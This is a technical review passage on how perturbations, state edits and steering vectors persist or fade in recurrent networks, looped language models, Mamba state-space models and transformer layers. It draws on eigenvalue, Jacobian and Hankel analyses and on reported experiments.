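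Mante, Sussillo and colleagues called ℓ₁ the selection vector in a 2013 article on the prefrontal cortex. They trained a recurrent network to judge either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue, a task that monkeys also performed. The network received both motion and colour information under either cue. Each cue moved the network's state to a different set of fixed points, where the selection vector overlapped with the relevant input and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. A pulse of irrelevant input moved the state, but the effect soon decayed. Whether a given injected vector persists can therefore depend on the context, even when the weights are the same.

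The sentiment networks fit this account well. At all the fixed points of the Yelp LSTM, positive and negative words projected onto ℓ₁ with opposite signs, and neutral words had projections near zero. The direction r₁ aligned with the curve of fixed points. The same was true of nearly all the other combinations of network and dataset.

The linear description is much better at explaining this mechanism than at replacing the network. Its prediction of the next state was off by about 10% for a single step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the limited capacity of linear models does not explain the drop. The task is also an easy test of this theory, because counting positive and negative words almost solves it. On Yelp,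 a classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy, and the LSTM reached 95.1%. On the IMDB film reviews, this type of classifier did better than all four recurrent networks.

When word order matters, eigenvectors along which signals fade quickly also matter. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" reverses the next four. Near the states these words produce, the Jacobian has the usual eigenvalue close to 1 for the tally, along with smaller eigenvalues linked to the fading effect of each modifier. With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional surface. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle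 for three categories.

### Memory without an eigenvalue near 1

A network can also have memory that its eigenvalues don't predict. Embree's 20 × 20 matrix with 1s in place of the 2s has only zero eigenvalues, and each of its 20 units passes its activity to the next unchanged. If a pulse of size 1 enters at the first unit, the summed activity of the units stays at exactly 1 for 20 steps and then falls to 0.

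Goldman proposed this kind of memory for the brain in a 2009 article, *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*. He pointed out that the chain doesn't have to be visible in the wiring. Its stages can be patterns of activity across all the neurons, so a network with dense connections in both directions can still contain a chain. The Schur decomposition separates these patterns.

In the same year Murphy and Miller described a two-stage version, which they called balanced amplification. A simple discrete analogue has one excitatory and one inhibitory population and a matrix with rows (5, −5) and (5, −5). Both eigenvalues are zero, but one extra unit of excitation, (1, 0), becomes (5, 5) at the next step and (0, 0) the step after that. A small imbalance between the populations produces a large joint response that ends quickly.

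In 2019, Kerg and colleagues combined chains with slow eigenvectors in a trainable network, the nnRNN. They write the recurrent matrix in its Schur form, keep the eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude, and learn the entries above the diagonal during training. The eigenvalues account for only part of the network's memory.

A chain's output looks the same as a line attractor's while the chain still holds the signal, but interventions can distinguish the two. The table compares the 20-unit chain with a line attractor that has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Both receive one unit of signal at step 0 and start with an output of 1.

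| Intervention at step 10 | Line attractor | Chain of 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output stays at 1 | Output is 1 until step 19, then 0 |
| Erase the direction that held the signal at step 5 | Output falls to 0 | Same as with no intervention |
| Add one unit along the direction that held the signal at step 5 | Output rises to 2 and stays there | Output is 2 until step 19, 1 until step 24, then 0 |

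A line attractor stores a signal along a fixed direction, so an intervention along that direction works equally well at any time. In a chain, the storage direction changes from stage to stage, so a perturbation lasts only until it has passed through the remaining stages.

In one test that bears on this choice, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set their networks to random states from the range seen in the task and ran them with no input. The movement per step fell towards zero within a few steps. In a chain, the state would have kept moving for as long as the signal lasted. A pure linear chain also has only one fixed point, the state with no activity, whereas these networks had a line of them. The long-term tally is therefore a line attractor, although short chains could still contribute to brief effects such as negation.

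### Looped language models

A looped language model passes its residual stream through the same block of transformer layers several times. It repeats one map, as a recurrent network does, but over depth instead of time. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once and only the looped state carries it forward. In a re-read loop, the block receives the encoded prompt again on every pass.

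Looped models are prone to instability in training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced much of the problem to a single matrix. They write each pass as

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Be + R(h(t), e)

where e is the encoded prompt, A and B are learned matrices, and R is what the transformer layers add. A takes the place of the identity in J = I + R, so it determines what happens to a signal that the layers leave alone. One earlier design fixes A as the identity. Another lets training choose any A, and in that design the training runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while in the runs that converged it stayed below 1.

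Prairie and colleagues' model, Parcae, uses a diagonal A with every diagonal entry constrained to lie between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested. The unconstrained model succeeded only at the lowest rate, and a version that relied on extra normalisation succeeded at the lowest two. In a separate comparison, an unconstrained looped model diverged, and constraining A was enough to make it train. Changing the eigenvalues thus had the predicted effect on stability, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

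The constraint does not guarantee that perturbations die out, because the full Jacobian is A plus the derivative of R, the layers' contribution. In one dimension, if A is 0.9 and the derivative of R is 0.3, each pass multiplies a perturbation by 1.2. If A is 1.1 and the derivative is −0.4, the factor is 0.7, so the perturbation shrinks even though A is above 1. Prairie and colleagues also use "spectral norm" and "spectral radius" interchangeably. The two are equal for Parcae's diagonal matrix, but for an unconstrained A, perturbations can grow temporarily even when the spectral radius is below 1.

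Normalisation limits the full Jacobian more directly. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, study a model that repeats one attention layer, adds the input again on each pass and then rescales every token's vector. They prove that the largest singular value of one pass is at most

(γ/R)(1 + η‖J_att‖)

Here γ is the largest learned scale factor, R is the smallest length of any token's vector just before rescaling, η is the step size, and J_att is the Jacobian of the attention layer. With invented values of γ = 1, R = 4, η = 1 and ‖J_att‖ = 2, the limit is 0.75, so every perturbation shrinks. This happens because rescaling divides a long vector and any perturbation to it by the same number.

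Tomihari and Karakida found that, in trained models, normalisation lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent and the best-performing models had a largest exponent close to zero. An exponent of zero corresponds to an eigenvalue of size 1, so this agrees with the findings from the sentiment networks. But the exponent does not identify the direction that persists, and a network can have an exponent near zero because it oscillates.

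### Editing a looped model

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, directly tested how long changes to the looped state last in two open models. Ouro-2.6B is a carry loop that runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 is a re-read loop that runs a core of four layers a variable number of times, 16 in their experiments. For each stage of the computation, they averaged Jacobians over 1,000 text passages. They then found the direction for a word by multiplying the transpose of the average Jacobian by the word's output vector. This is Pᵀc, the most efficient steering direction for that word, with the average Jacobian in place of P.

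Concepts can persist across Huginn's passes, but two experiments rule out an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 as the explanation. Given a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the model has "Tokyo" as its top-ranked readable concept by the second or third pass, and the concept is still there near the sixteenth. In one experiment, Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input from the eighth pass onwards and left the looped state untouched. Across their test prompts, the median rank of the correct answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

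Wang and Reid's other experiment is more convincing, because removing a model's usual input puts it in an unfamiliar condition. In this experiment, they replaced the repeated input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 configurations the final output changed to the new prompt's answer, even when the change came after 12 of the 16 passes. The old answer faded within about two passes. The looped state therefore has a short memory, and the concept persists because the prompt enters again on every pass. In the linear theory, this persistence is the response to a constant input, (I − A)⁻¹s, which can last indefinitely even when every eigenvalue of A is small.

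The effects of edits in Huginn were also short-lived. Wang and Reid replaced one concept in the middle of a chain of reasoning with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. An edit near the end of the loop succeeded in 13% of trials, the same rate as edits at three separate stages, while an edit a few passes earlier succeeded in only 3%. Success rates were low partly because Huginn answered fewer than half of these questions correctly without any edit.

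In Ouro, an edit had to cover every remaining pass to have its full effect.

| Passes edited in Ouro | Answers that changed to match the edit |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

With 192 trials, the differences among the three single-pass results could be due to chance, but the failures had different causes. When an edit to pass 2 failed, the new answer had typically risen to rank 7 by the end of that pass, then fell to rank 44 by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Later passes had recomputed the original answer from the context. When an edit to pass 4 failed, the original answer was already in first place before the edit, and the new one reached only rank 11.

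Ouro's ability to undo a change also depends on how many directions the change covers. Removing one concept's direction during pass 2 altered none of 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions that together described much of the state's readable content left only 6 of the 42 correct. Removing ten random word directions did little damage, so the number of directions alone does not explain the result. Tests that use a single direction can make a looped model appear more resistant to perturbations than it is.

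The average Jacobian of one pass can also fail to predict the effect of several passes, because multiplying averages is different from averaging products. When Wang and Reid multiplied average Jacobians for successive stretches of Huginn's computation, the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.84 with the average measured over the whole stretch. In Ouro the similarity was 0.94 or higher. Eigenvalues of an average pass would therefore be a poor basis for predicting persistence in Huginn, even though the model repeats one map and its average Jacobians are nearly the same on every pass, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 between matching stages.

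### Feedback through the output

Every language model contains one more loop, because its output becomes part of its input. Ordinary generation picks one token at a time, which makes the loop discontinuous. Some recent methods instead feed back an average of all the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), weighted by the model's probabilities. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied this version with a fixed prompt followed by a single average embedding, which the model replaces at every step. Every step then applies the same smooth map, so all the usual tools work.

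Jones added a steering vector halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The vector was the difference in mean activation between eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. Depending on the vector's strength and the temperature (a setting that spreads probability over more tokens as it rises), the model either settled into a repeating phrase or became chaotic. Jones counted a run as chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent was above 0.001 and it had no detectable period. In one wide scan, 6.8% of settings were chaotic. Three random vectors of the same length gave 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5%, so the chaos does not depend on the vector's meaning.

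The Jacobian of the loop has a simple form when the model uses the same embeddings for input and output:

(1/T) Σ J

T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the whole network, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's predicted probabilities. Σ is large when several tokens with very different embeddings are likely, because a slight shift in their probabilities moves the average embedding a long way. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The steering vector does not appear in the formula because it is the same at every state, but it changes which tokens are likely and the network's operating point.

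In this small model, most of the growth that came with steering arose from competition between tokens. At the same temperature, the output step, from the network's final activation to the next embedding, amplified perturbations about 13 times as much in chaotic runs as in runs with almost no steering. Amplification inside the network was nearly unchanged. The result was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering reduced growth inside the network and its effect on the output step was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

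In the experiments, the largest singular value of a single step was almost useless for predicting growth, because it implied possible growth in every run, including the periodic ones. In a sample of 24 runs, the largest singular value gave the right sign for the long-run exponent in 13 cases when Jones used one step at a time, and in 22 when he used products of 16 steps. These products are computed from the run itself, so they measure its behaviour more than they forecast it from the weights.

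For repeating phrases, eigenvalues predicted very well how perturbations change. If a loop repeats every eight steps, the product of its eight Jacobians is one fixed matrix, and its eigenvalues describe what happens to a small perturbation on each trip around the loop. In one such loop the largest eigenvalue was 0.0110, which predicts a growth rate of ln(0.0110)/8 = −0.564 per step. The rate measured in a separate implementation of the model was also −0.564. The next eigenvalue was tens of thousands of times smaller, so any small perturbation soon lay along a single direction as it shrank.

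Eigenvalues stop being informative when one of them reaches exactly 1 and the repeating phrase is about to vanish. Jones then added a second-order term. Near the vanished loop, the distance u along the critical direction follows

u′ = u + aε + bu²

where u′ is the distance after one more trip around the loop, ε is how far the steering strength has passed the critical value, and a and b come from the network's derivatives. The formula predicts how long the model lingers near the old phrase before it moves on. Jones fixed the predictions in advance, and 42 of 48 were within one trip of the measured time.

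Small perturbations grew in the chaotic runs. Jones ran each of 384 settings twice in double precision, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding in the last digits. Of the 192 chaotic pairs, 190 separated by more than 1%, at close to the time their Lyapunov exponents implied. Of the 192 periodic pairs, 182 stayed together for all 1,500 steps. With bfloat16, a much coarser number format that is common in practice, almost all pairs separated within a step or two, including periodic ones, because the rounding errors were large enough to hide the difference between chaotic and periodic runs.

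Ordinary generation behaves differently. Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to the prompt embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and had it generate text by always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of cases, the perturbed and unperturbed runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs separated abruptly. The distance did not follow a smooth exponential curve, so a fitted Lyapunov exponent described it poorly. Jaca and colleagues still regard the sensitivity as a sign of chaos, but prefer to measure it by the number of tokens before the first difference.

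The formula for the smooth loop helps explain the jumps. As the temperature approaches zero, Σ/T approaches zero wherever one token is clearly ahead, so a small perturbation has no effect on the next input. Close to a tie, an arbitrarily small perturbation can replace one token with another. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on the gap between the two leading tokens, which the eigenvalues of a Jacobian do not measure.

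Until a token changes, the perturbation can reach later steps only through attention to earlier tokens. Jaca and colleagues confirmed this by restricting how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt before any difference appeared, so the runs never separated. With long windows, the altered prompt remained in range and the runs eventually separated.

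Attention also preserves the effects of deliberate steering. *VERS* (2026) reports an experiment that reduced a reasoning model's expressions of doubt by adding a steering vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in one answer. The vector removed 99% to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, so its effect did not fade. The additions also did not build up and damage the text, although every later token could attend to the altered states. This may be because paragraph breaks made up only 3% to 5% of all tokens. In earlier work that *VERS* cites, changing the state at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

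## How long does a change to the memory of a state-space model last?

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose state update is linear in the state. Among working language models, it comes closest to the theory of repeated matrix multiplication. The best-known examples are the three versions of Mamba, which appeared between 2023 and 2026. Leaving out some details, one Mamba layer computes

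s(t) = A(t)s(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)s(t)

Here x(t) is the layer's input at token t, s(t) is its state and y(t) is its output. B(t) determines what the layer writes into the state, C(t) what it reads out, and A(t) how much of the old state it keeps.

### Decay in the three versions of Mamba

At token t, the layer multiplies each state coordinate by exp(−aΔ(t)), where the rate a and the step size Δ(t) are both positive. The layer computes Δ(t) from the token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that a large step size erases more of the old state and writes the current token more strongly.

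In Mamba-1, every coordinate has its own decay rate, so A(t) is a diagonal matrix with different entries. Mamba-2 divides each layer into heads and uses one decay rate for all the coordinates in a head, which shrinks the head's state without changing its direction. Mamba-3 groups the coordinates into pairs, and at each token it shrinks every pair and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token. Liang and Song (2026) compare the three versions in these terms in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*. The table shows how an edit of (1, 1) to two coordinates changes over ten tokens, using invented values for A(t).

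| Version | A(t) at every token | Edit after ten tokens | Length remaining | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Decays of 0.99 and 0.9 | (0.90, 0.35) | 69% | 24° |
| Mamba-2 | Decay of 0.95 for both | (0.60, 0.60) | 60% | 0° |
| Mamba-3 | Decay of 0.95, rotation by 9° | (−0.60, 0.60) | 60% | 90° |

All these matrices are normal, so an edit cannot grow before it decays. Although A(t) changes from token to token, the eigenvalues of the product are still the products of the individual matrices' eigenvalues, because diagonal matrices share the same eigenvectors and rotations in one plane add their angles.

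Rotation reduces how much repeated edits to the state build up. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes an early form of steering that added a vector to an LSTM's state at every time step, so that the vector's information would fade more slowly than after a single injection. With a decay of 0.95 and no rotation, adding one unit per token builds up to 20 units. With a rotation of 9° per token, the total reaches only 6.2, because each new unit points in a different direction from what remains of the earlier ones. Trained models behave similarly. When Liang and Song removed the rotation from Mamba-3, new writes lined up more closely with the existing state, and the state grew larger.

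### An edit to the state when the text is fixed

Suppose an experimenter adds δ to one layer's state at token t and then runs the model on the same text as before. The layer computes A, B and C from its input. That input comes from earlier layers, which receive nothing from the edited state. The edited and unedited runs therefore have the same A, B and C in this layer, and the writes cancel when we subtract one run from the other. After k tokens the difference is

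A(t+k) … A(t+2)A(t+1)δ

For a single coordinate with a fixed rate and no rotation, this is δ multiplied by

exp(−a(Δ(t+1) + … + Δ(t+k)))

*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang et al., 2025) derives the same expression for the influence of early tokens on later ones. The update is linear in the state, so the formula holds for edits of any size, unlike a linearisation around a fixed point. It applies only to edits of the state, because a vector added to the residual stream before the layer also changes Δ, B and C.

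With a decay of 0.99 per token, half of an edit remains after about 69 tokens and 1% after about 458. With a decay of 0.9, the figures are about 7 and 44 tokens. But a single token with a large step size can erase most of an edit. If the rate is 1, a step size of 0.01 gives a decay of 0.99, while a step size of 5 leaves only 0.7% of the edit. That is as much as would remain after 500 tokens with a step size of 0.01.

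Average decays can therefore be misleading. Suppose 99 tokens have a decay of 0.99 and one has a step size of 5. The average decay is 0.98, which would leave 13% of an edit after all 100 tokens, but only 0.25% actually remains. In Mamba-2, the token with the large step size clears the whole head. In Mamba-1, it can clear one coordinate and leave another nearly untouched, since a coordinate with a rate of 0.01 would keep 95% of its value.

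Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, tested a related prediction about how much a layer's output changes when some state coordinates stop contributing to it. The coordinates in a Mamba-1 channel do not interact, so the channel's output is the sum of their separate contributions. Bhattacharya used this to predict the change, then removed those contributions in the running layer to check. Over 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of coordinates, the typical prediction was off by about one part in a million.

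*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 layer is never positive, so edits cannot grow exponentially over time. This is because every decay is below 1, so any product of decays is too. The same argument works for Mamba-3, because rotations do not change lengths. But the theorem doesn't determine how long an edit lasts, since it holds equally for a decay of 0.1 and one of 0.9999.

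Halloran and colleagues tested the effect of small errors in practice by running models with less precise arithmetic. With the coarser of two number formats, Mamba's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam changed by 0.48 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for transformers trained on the same data. With the finer format, the changes were 0.10 points for Mamba and 0.13 for transformers. Mamba had a clearer advantage when they fine-tuned the models in reduced precision. These experiments measure final accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how a particular edit decays.

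An edit's effect can grow over depth even when the state is stable over time. While an edit lasts, it changes the layer's output by C(t) times what remains of the edit, and this change enters the residual stream. Later layers then compute different step sizes and write different things into their own states, where the effects can outlast the original edit. No equally simple formula describes these later effects. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid computed Jacobians of Mamba-2's residual stream at 200 positions in different texts. The average cosine similarity between two of these Jacobians was only 0.03 in the first layer and rose to 0.54 near the end of the network.

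### When the edit changes the text

If the model is generating text, an edit may change which token it picks, and the new token affects every layer, including those before the edited one. From then on the two runs have different gates. Writing A′, B′ and x′ for the edited run, the difference between the states follows

δ(t) = A′(t)δ(t−1) + [A′(t) − A(t)]s(t−1) + B′(t)x′(t) − B(t)x(t)

The first term is the familiar decay. The other terms do not depend on the size of the earlier difference, so they can create a large difference even after the edit has almost vanished. With a decay of 0.9, only 1% of an edit remains after 44 tokens. But if the edit turned a "yes" into a "no" at the first token, the "no" is still in the text, and the model has based everything since then on it.

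In a transformer, an edit can also affect later tokens through attention, even when the text stays the same. Jones notes that steering the prompt's tokens at one layer also changes the keys and values that later layers compute for them, and these stored vectors do not decay with time. A Mamba layer doesn't store keys and values for individual tokens, so the only trace of an edit within that layer is what remains in the state.

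### Decay and very long texts

A's eigenvalues also affect how well Mamba works on texts longer than those used in training. If a coordinate has a constant decay λ and receives independent random writes of typical size 1, its average squared value approaches 1/(1 − λ²). This limit is about 5.3 for a decay of 0.9, 50 for 0.99 and 500 for 0.999. Coordinates with a decay closer to 1 also take longer to approach their limits. Under a constant input, a coordinate with a decay of 0.9995 needs about 2,000 tokens to reach 63% of its limit, so it never reaches full size during training on texts of that length.

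Lu and colleagues found both very slow and very fast decay in every layer of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. They left the step size out of the calculation, so these values are not the decays that apply to any actual token. On a collection of books, the largest state norm in the model was 159 after 1,000 tokens and 166 after 4,000, but 876 after 8,000 and 1,243 after 64,000. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar jump in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for a model of the same type and size on the same collection. Perplexity was 15 at 4,000 tokens, 129 at 8,000 and 1,142 at 16,000.

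This match is only a correlation, but Lu and colleagues also changed the eigenvalues of trained models. They moved the largest and smallest values of A's spectrum away from the extremes, which improved performance on long texts in cases where rescaling the step size failed. The two changes differ because the step size affects both how much the layer keeps and how strongly it writes, while the rate a affects only how much it keeps.

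Making information last longer does not guarantee that the model can use it. Wang and colleagues built a version of Mamba-2 with weaker decay and compared it with LongMamba, which extends the model's range by filtering out tokens. The version with weaker decay had a lower average perplexity than LongMamba (13.0 against 13.7) but also a lower score on a benchmark of long-text tasks (9.6 against 13.7). Wang and colleagues argue that a state of fixed size cannot distinguish all possible histories, however slowly it decays.

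### Hankel singular values

For a signal in the state to matter, the model has to read it. Hankel singular values measure how easily inputs write to a state direction and how strongly the output depends on it, as *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains. When A, B and C are constant, we first compute two matrices:

W_c = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

W_o = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + …

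W_c measures how strongly past inputs drive each direction of the state. W_o measures how much a signal in each direction contributes to present and future outputs. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o. For a single coordinate with decay λ, write strength b and read strength c, there is just one:

σ = |bc|/(1 − λ²)

An edit to the state skips the writing step, so its total effect depends only on W_o. A unit edit to one coordinate produces outputs whose squares sum to c²/(1 − λ²). The table compares three invented coordinates.

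| Decay | Write strength | Read strength | Tokens until half remains | Hankel singular value | Total squared output from a unit edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 69 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 7 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Editing the slowest coordinate has the least effect, because the model's output barely depends on it. The last coordinate has the smallest Hankel singular value, but editing it has as much effect as editing the second. A low value can therefore mean that the model rarely uses a direction when it is not edited, even though an edit there would have a large effect.

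In a trained Mamba model, A, B and C change with every token, so researchers estimate these quantities from sample texts, most of them to shrink the state and save memory. *GHOST* (2026) scores each state coordinate of Mamba-2 by multiplying the two factors. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) instead uses directions that combine several coordinates. Its estimates leave out A, which is possible because the state of a Mamba-2 head decays at the same rate in every direction, so the eigenvalues cannot rank the directions.

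Shang and colleagues found that one direction typically holds 87% to 93% of the squared size of a head's state. This direction lies close to the average of what is written to the state, so it mostly stores a running average of the context. The output depends on many more directions, most of which hold little of the state's total size. Shang and colleagues halved the state by keeping the directions with the highest Hankel singular values, and kept more directions in layers where those values were spread more evenly. This raised perplexity by 0.3 on average across five models. Halving the state with *GHOST* raised it by 1.6.

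Memory for specific facts was more fragile. In one test, the model had to recall a five-digit number from earlier in the text. When only a quarter of the state's directions were kept, dividing them among the layers according to the Hankel values preserved 77% of the full model's recall, while giving every layer the same number preserved only 5%. In the models tested, about three layers accounted for most of this ability. These experiments remove directions, so they test which ones the model needs. Those may differ from the ones that respond best to an added vector.

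A single ranking may also fail to suit every text. Bhattacharya kept half of the state coordinates in each channel and compared a fixed choice with one made separately for each passage. In the most affected layer of each model, the separate choice roughly halved the output error. This is an upper limit on what a practical method could gain, because the coordinates were chosen and tested on the same passage. Bhattacharya then replaced one varying quantity at a time with its average to find why the important coordinates differ between texts. Most of the difference came from B(t), which controls how the model writes to the state, and some came from C(t), which controls how it reads from the state. Almost none came from the step size, which affects how quickly the state decays.

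### Reading and steering the state

Wang and Reid's study tested both reading and steering. They took the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word from average Jacobians as in their study of looped models, and applied it to Mamba's recurrent states. They made two versions. The readout-only version follows an edit through the current output y(t) and then through later layers. The full-path version also includes the edit's effect through future states of the same layer. If r(t) is the readout-only derivative at token t, the full-path derivative is

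g(t) = r(t) + r(t+1)A(t+1) + r(t+2)A(t+2)A(t+1) + …

Each term is the effect of reading the edit at one token, reduced by the decay up to that point.

Wang and Reid tested how reliably the lens recovered the intermediate concepts a model needs to reach an answer. In Mamba-2, the lens did better on the recurrent state than on the residual stream for all six types of task. On arithmetic, it scored 0.80 on the state and 0.46 on the residual stream, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other models, the state was better on four or five of the six. When the prompt asked Mamba-2 about the US state where the Space Needle is located, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word in one layer's recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 in every layer for part of that span. Not every concept followed this pattern, and for one question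 the intermediate answer was readable only in the residual stream.

They also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words were still readable near the end. The count was 7.5 for the recurrent state of Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer. The two versions of the lens gave almost the same count for Mamba-1, 7.5 for the full path and 7.8 for the readout alone. The count includes only words the lens can find, so the states may hold more.

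For steering, they took the lens directions for an old concept and a new one, scaled them to unit vectors p and q, and changed the state or residual stream h to

h + |h·p|(q − p)

One task was to name a member of a category, and an edit succeeded if the new word, such as "Brazil" instead of "Canada", entered the model's top five. The other task required a further step. For example, when the question is about an elephant's nose, replacing "elephant" with "snake" should change the answer to "tongue".

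| Model | Naming the new word, state edited | Two-step answer, state edited | Two-step answer, residual stream edited | Two-step answer, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Random edits of the same size almost never succeeded at the naming task, so the direction of the edit mattered. On the two-step task, each model gave the requested answer once without any edit, so the state edits produced 15 new successes in Mamba-3 and almost none in the other two models. The state edits in Mamba-3 stopped working when Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream. In 74 of the 90 joint trials, the model output the new concept itself, such as "snake". It did the same in 63 trials when they edited only the residual stream, so the residual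 edit appears to override the state edit.

The conflict depends on how the edit is made. An older rule, which uses h·p without the absolute value, succeeded in 12 trials on Mamba-3's state, 3 on its residual stream and 14 on both together. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) had earlier found milder interference in Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent model. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

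When Wang and Reid edited Mamba-2's state in the naming task, the full-path direction steered better than the readout-only direction, with 258 successes against 188. With the older rule on the two-step task, the full-path direction did worse, with 12 successes against 19 on Mamba-3 and 1 against 7 on Mamba-1. To first order, the full-path direction should steer better because it includes every route from the state to the output. But this prediction need not hold here, because the edits were not small and the directions were averages over many prompts.

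A concept can also be readable in the state without being necessary for the answer. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's states, all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. After a similar removal from the residual stream, only 22 of the 37 stayed correct.

These steering results don't show how long a single edit lasts, because Wang and Reid edited the state at every token of the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, however, added a state vector only once, at the last token before the response, to influence the content of a story. To test the decay formula directly, one could edit the state once, run the model on a fixed text, and compare the edit's effect at each later token with the product of the decays.

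In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) steered models by multiplying activations instead of adding a vector. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, they found a layer where information seemed to pass through a narrow set of parameters. They identified parts of its activations that varied strongly with the input, a variation they attribute to the step size, and kept those whose removal reduced accuracy. They multiplied the most important parts by 5 and the others by 2. They tuned the settings once for each model on general text, and the method improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

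The gain shows that the strength of a layer's activations can limit performance, but it is weak evidence that a few special directions are responsible. The selection kept 668 of 768 candidates (87%), so the method amplifies most of the layer. For a fixed text, the method also doesn't change how long information lasts in that layer's state, because A(t) depends on the layer's input, not on how strongly the rest of the network responds to the layer's output.

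## What do the layers of a trained transformer do to small perturbations?

A transformer applies a different map at every layer, so what happens to a small perturbation depends on how dozens of layer Jacobians combine. Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians for three open language models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and 2,560 dimensions. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and computed every layer's Jacobian at the last token's activation.

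They also analysed OLMo before training, when its weights were random. Properties that the untrained and trained networks share come from the architecture, and the rest come from training.

### Changes with depth

In Llama, the self-alignment of J rises from about 0.04 in layer 2 (counting from 0) to about 0.70 in layer 29, while the Henrici departure from normality falls from 0.91 to 0.47. Early layers amplify one set of directions and write the result into a largely different set. In late layers, J is closer to a normal matrix. The table shows average self-alignment in the early, middle and late layers of each model.

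| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Value for unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.016 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.016 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.025 |

Before training, most of OLMo's layers are nearly normal, with eigenvalues close to 1. Training makes all three parts of the network less normal and changes the late layers least. In Gemma's early layers, the average self-alignment is below the value for unrelated directions, and the minimum, 0.0003, is in layer 9, near the start of the middle group. These layers write almost entirely outside the directions they amplify most.

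Much of the rise in self-alignment comes from the skip connection. In Llama, the self-alignment of R stays below about 0.20 at every depth, so the layers' own contributions remain strongly non-normal. Their relative size shrinks with depth, as ‖R‖_F/‖J‖_F falls from 0.963 at the start of the network to 0.518 at the end. If R is unrelated to the identity, these ratios mean that a layer at the start adds a vector of length about 3.6 to a random perturbation of length 1, while a layer at the end adds one of length about 0.6.

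In Llama, the condition number of a Jacobian (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) is around a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million after that. The largest singular value is fairly stable across the middle and late layers, so most of the later rise comes from the smallest one shrinking. Late layers nearly erase perturbations in some directions, but they do not amplify others much more than the middle layers do.

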